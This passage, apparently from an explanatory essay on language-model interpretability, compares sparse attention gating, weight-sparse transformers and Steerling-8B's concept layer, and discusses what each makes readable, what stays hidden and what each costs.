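expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target)

and adjusting λ as it goes. While the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates increases. When the loss is too high, λ rises and the model can recover.

Draye and colleagues let the loss rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo-7B, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 2% and 4%, respectively. This increase allowed them to remove all but 0.22% of GPT-2's links and 0.44% of OLMo's. The sparse OLMo largely retained the original's performance on a range of benchmarks.

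The researchers trained these models on texts of only 64 and 512 tokens, which hardly tests long-range links. In a preliminary experiment, they also trained Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, the sparse version scored 0.919 and 0.922, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for a version with ordinary attention. This is good evidence that sparse links can span thousands of tokens. But finding one hidden fact may need only a few links, so we can infer little from this result about tasks that combine evidence from many places.

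The percentages also don't show how the number of links grows with the length of the text. The last column below is based on the assumption that the percentages refer to all links a decoder could use, from each position to itself and to earlier positions.

| Model | Tokens in a text | Links kept | Average links per position in one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 |
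| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | about 16 |

In GPT-2, a position receives information through about 10 links in the whole model, few enough for an analyst to look at each one. OLMo-7B has 32 heads per layer, and a position has about 36 links in every layer. If these links all led to different positions, two layers would be enough to reach all 512 tokens, so sparse attention of this kind doesn't by itself stop a late hidden state from blending the whole text.

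#### What becomes readable

The gates make it easier to find the parts of a model that matter for a task. Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced each one's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked parts they had to keep, with the rest frozen, to recover 90% of the original preference. For copying a sequence of letters, the ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across all tasks, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

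Sparse attention also simplifies attribution graphs, where many heads can carry the influence between two features. Given "The opposite of 'large' is", GPT-2 has to predict "small". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. These heads read from the position of "large", but features for "opposite" also helped determine the keys there, so the attention to "large" still depended on another word.

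#### What stays hidden

A closed gate stops a position from contributing to a head's output, but the position can still have a removal effect. The formula calculates the softmax over all positions before it applies the gates, so closed positions still count in the divisor. Suppose a head has keys of 64 numbers, so it divides each q · k by 8. One position has q · k = 8 and an open gate, while 100 others have q · k = −8 and closed gates. The open position gets a weight of 0.069. Deleting the other 100 tokens while keeping the query the same would raise that weight to 1 and make the head's output more than 14 times as large.

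The sparse model also works differently from the original. For two of the GPT-2 tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both models. Individual links overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they want training to reorganise the computation. But an auditor can't use the sparse model to determine why the original gave an answer.

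The developer could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model itself. This is fairly realistic for GPT-2 and OLMo because their loss rises only slightly. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU. The sparse model wouldn't be faster, however, because the software still computes a score for every pair of positions and runs slightly slower than the standard implementation.

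### Sparse weights

Even with few links between positions, each link carries a vector of hundreds of numbers, which may represent many things at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections inside the model instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about 1 weight in 1,000. These weights are the model's learned parameters, not attention weights, so any position can still attend to any earlier one.

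The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other part of the model at its average value. When sparse and ordinary models had the same general prediction loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

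The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. An early feed-forward layer computes two numbers at the opening quotation mark, one for whether a quotation mark is there and one for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The popular reading of attention is correct for this circuit, and an analyst can verify it by checking each connection.

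Another circuit shows that readable attention doesn't have to be sparse. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends about equally to every token so far. Its value is positive at opening brackets and close to zero elsewhere, so its output is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head compares this average with a threshold. A heatmap of the first head's attention would be uniformly grey and wouldn't show what the head does, although the researchers could describe that in a sentence.

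This description also predicts a failure on long inputs. Suppose each opening bracket has a value of 1. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The circuit can therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the full model did leave out the second bracket on longer lists. Correctly predicting an error on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a clear diagram is. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

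The sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is largely because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. The researchers say such models are unlikely ever to be as capable as frontier models. Most of their models also had a context of 256 tokens, so the failure on long lists is evidence about the effect of length only within short contexts.

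Some of the models' computation remains hard to read too. Interpreting each of the three circuits by hand took the researchers about a day of work, even though they had chosen circuits that seemed simple. They also concede that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the activity of irrelevant parts with any value it normally takes, rather than its average, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing.

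To learn about ordinary models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate its hidden states into those of an existing dense model and back. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's hidden states. The dense model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark after a double one. This suggests that the two models represent the type of mark in related ways, but one successful edit doesn't show that they share a whole circuit.

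### A concept layer after dense mixing

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, restricts mixing only at the last step. Its transformer uses dense attention, and a layer of concepts then represents each final hidden state before the model computes its logits. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the model and the standard they designed it to meet.

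They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity, for a stated set of interventions. A model is inherently interpretable if its training also ensures the other three conditions in the table.

| Condition | What it requires | How Steerling-8B tries to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The scores predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated error | Logits are a linear function of the concepts |
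| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention | The model trains on text with masked tokens |
| Nativeness | The scored variables take part in computing the output | The concept layer lies between the transformer and the logits |
| Interpretation | Each variable's description fits what it encodes | The training text has labels for over 33,000 concepts |
| Coverage | The scored variables account for a stated share of the prediction | Training penalises what the concepts fail to reconstruct |

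This standard is more precise than asking whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, because it specifies which interventions count and how much error is acceptable. It also fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. But an explanation is only as informative as the interventions it covers. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard doesn't make every neuron or head understandable.

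#### The exact split

For any possible next token, the logit is

logit = sum over named concepts + sum over unnamed concepts + remainder

Each term in the sums is the concept's activation times a fixed number for that token. The named concepts come from the labels, and the model learns a much larger set of unnamed concepts to cover what the labels miss.

The split is exact because the remainder is whatever is left of the hidden state after subtracting the concepts. The parts would add up even if the concepts were random directions. The split is informative only if the remainder is small, the named concepts account for much of the model's output, and their names are right.

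To measure the concepts' contribution, the researchers add the absolute values of the named and unnamed sums, then divide by the total absolute value of those sums and the remainder. This can overstate the concepts' role when the parts cancel. If the named concepts add 4.0 to a logit, the unnamed ones −3.4 and the remainder 0.4, the logit is 1.0. The concepts' share is then 95%, although the logit would be 40% lower without the remainder. The measure also counts unnamed concepts in full, even though a reader learns little from them until someone works out what they mean.

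A blind comparison gives the names some support. People saw words typical of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well possible names fitted them. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. This shows that the names suit the word lists, but it doesn't show that the variables in the model encode the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is still possible, for example if a variable called "sports" also carried information about gender.

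#### A trained baseline for missing tokens

The mask token addresses the objection that text with gaps is unlike anything the model has seen. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The masking rate in training varies from block to block, from none of the tokens to all of them, so text with gaps is normal input for the model.

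A mask marks a place where the model has to work out the missing word, so masking a word is different from removing it. If someone masks "good" in a glowing review, the model may infer a similar word from the context and barely change its output. The test then measures what the word adds to the rest of the text, which is sensible to measure but doesn't show what would happen without the word.

Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the drop in the logit when a mask replaces the token, but they calculate it with integrated gradients, using the mask as the reference. Training covers only the two ends of the path from the mask's vector to the token's vector, although they describe the model as trained on that path. The points in between correspond to no token. Integrated gradients did badly in You and colleagues' removal tests on BERT. The method may do better on Steerling-8B, but replacing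 each token with the mask and rerunning the model would measure the defined score directly.

#### What it costs

The researchers compared models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of training compute, using both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. They report that the concepts imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale, while all their measures of interpretability improved. The layer accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B, and they expect it to account for less than 1% in frontier-size models.

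Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size, which had trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of less training. The paired comparisons are better evidence, and they suggest that concept-level explanation need not reduce performance much. But these are the developer's own tests, and some of the interpretability measures track the same quantities that the training optimises. A more independent measure is whether the words that a concept promotes match its name. Training doesn't target this directly, but another language model judged the matches.

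### From a concept back to the text

An exact split over concepts doesn't show which input positions activated each concept. Steerling-8B computes a concept's activation from the final hidden state, after every layer has mixed information between positions. It can list influential tokens and influential concepts separately, but the lists don't link the two. For example, the token "not" and the concept "negation" could both be listed as influential even if "not" didn't activate "negation".

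The training labels don't settle this either. They apply to chunks of about 150 tokens of web text, or 256 tokens of mathematics or code, and say only that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk. If kₜ is the concept's activation at token t, the model's score for the chunk is

chunk score = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

where the product covers the chunk's masked tokens. One activation of 0.9 is enough for a score of at least 0.9, wherever it occurs. Nothing in this formula favours activating "negation" at the word "not" rather than at the next comma, or basing it on nearby evidence rather than on the general tone of the document.

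An analyst could connect the lists by masking tokens and recording the change in a concept's activation rather than in the logit. This would also test locality, as blurring body parts did for the bird models. Masking one token at a time would take 100,000 runs for a text of 100,000 tokens, but masking random blocks, as Stremmel and colleagues do, could cut this to about a thousand.

Sparse attention could also make it easier to trace a concept's activation back to the text. If the activation depended on only a few links in each layer, an analyst could follow them and use masking to check the result. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with other kinds of sparsity and with methods that keep features from overlapping. A concept layer would be a natural addition, because sparse links show where information travels but not what it represents.

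It is uncertain whether this would work at the lengths people now use. If the share of open links stayed at 0.4%, a position in a 100,000-token text would have about 200 links per head, too many to follow by hand. The share might fall in longer texts, since a head that retrieves one distant fact doesn't require more links as the text grows. The 8,192-token experiment measured accuracy and the share of open links, but not the size of the circuits. Draye and colleagues call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge.
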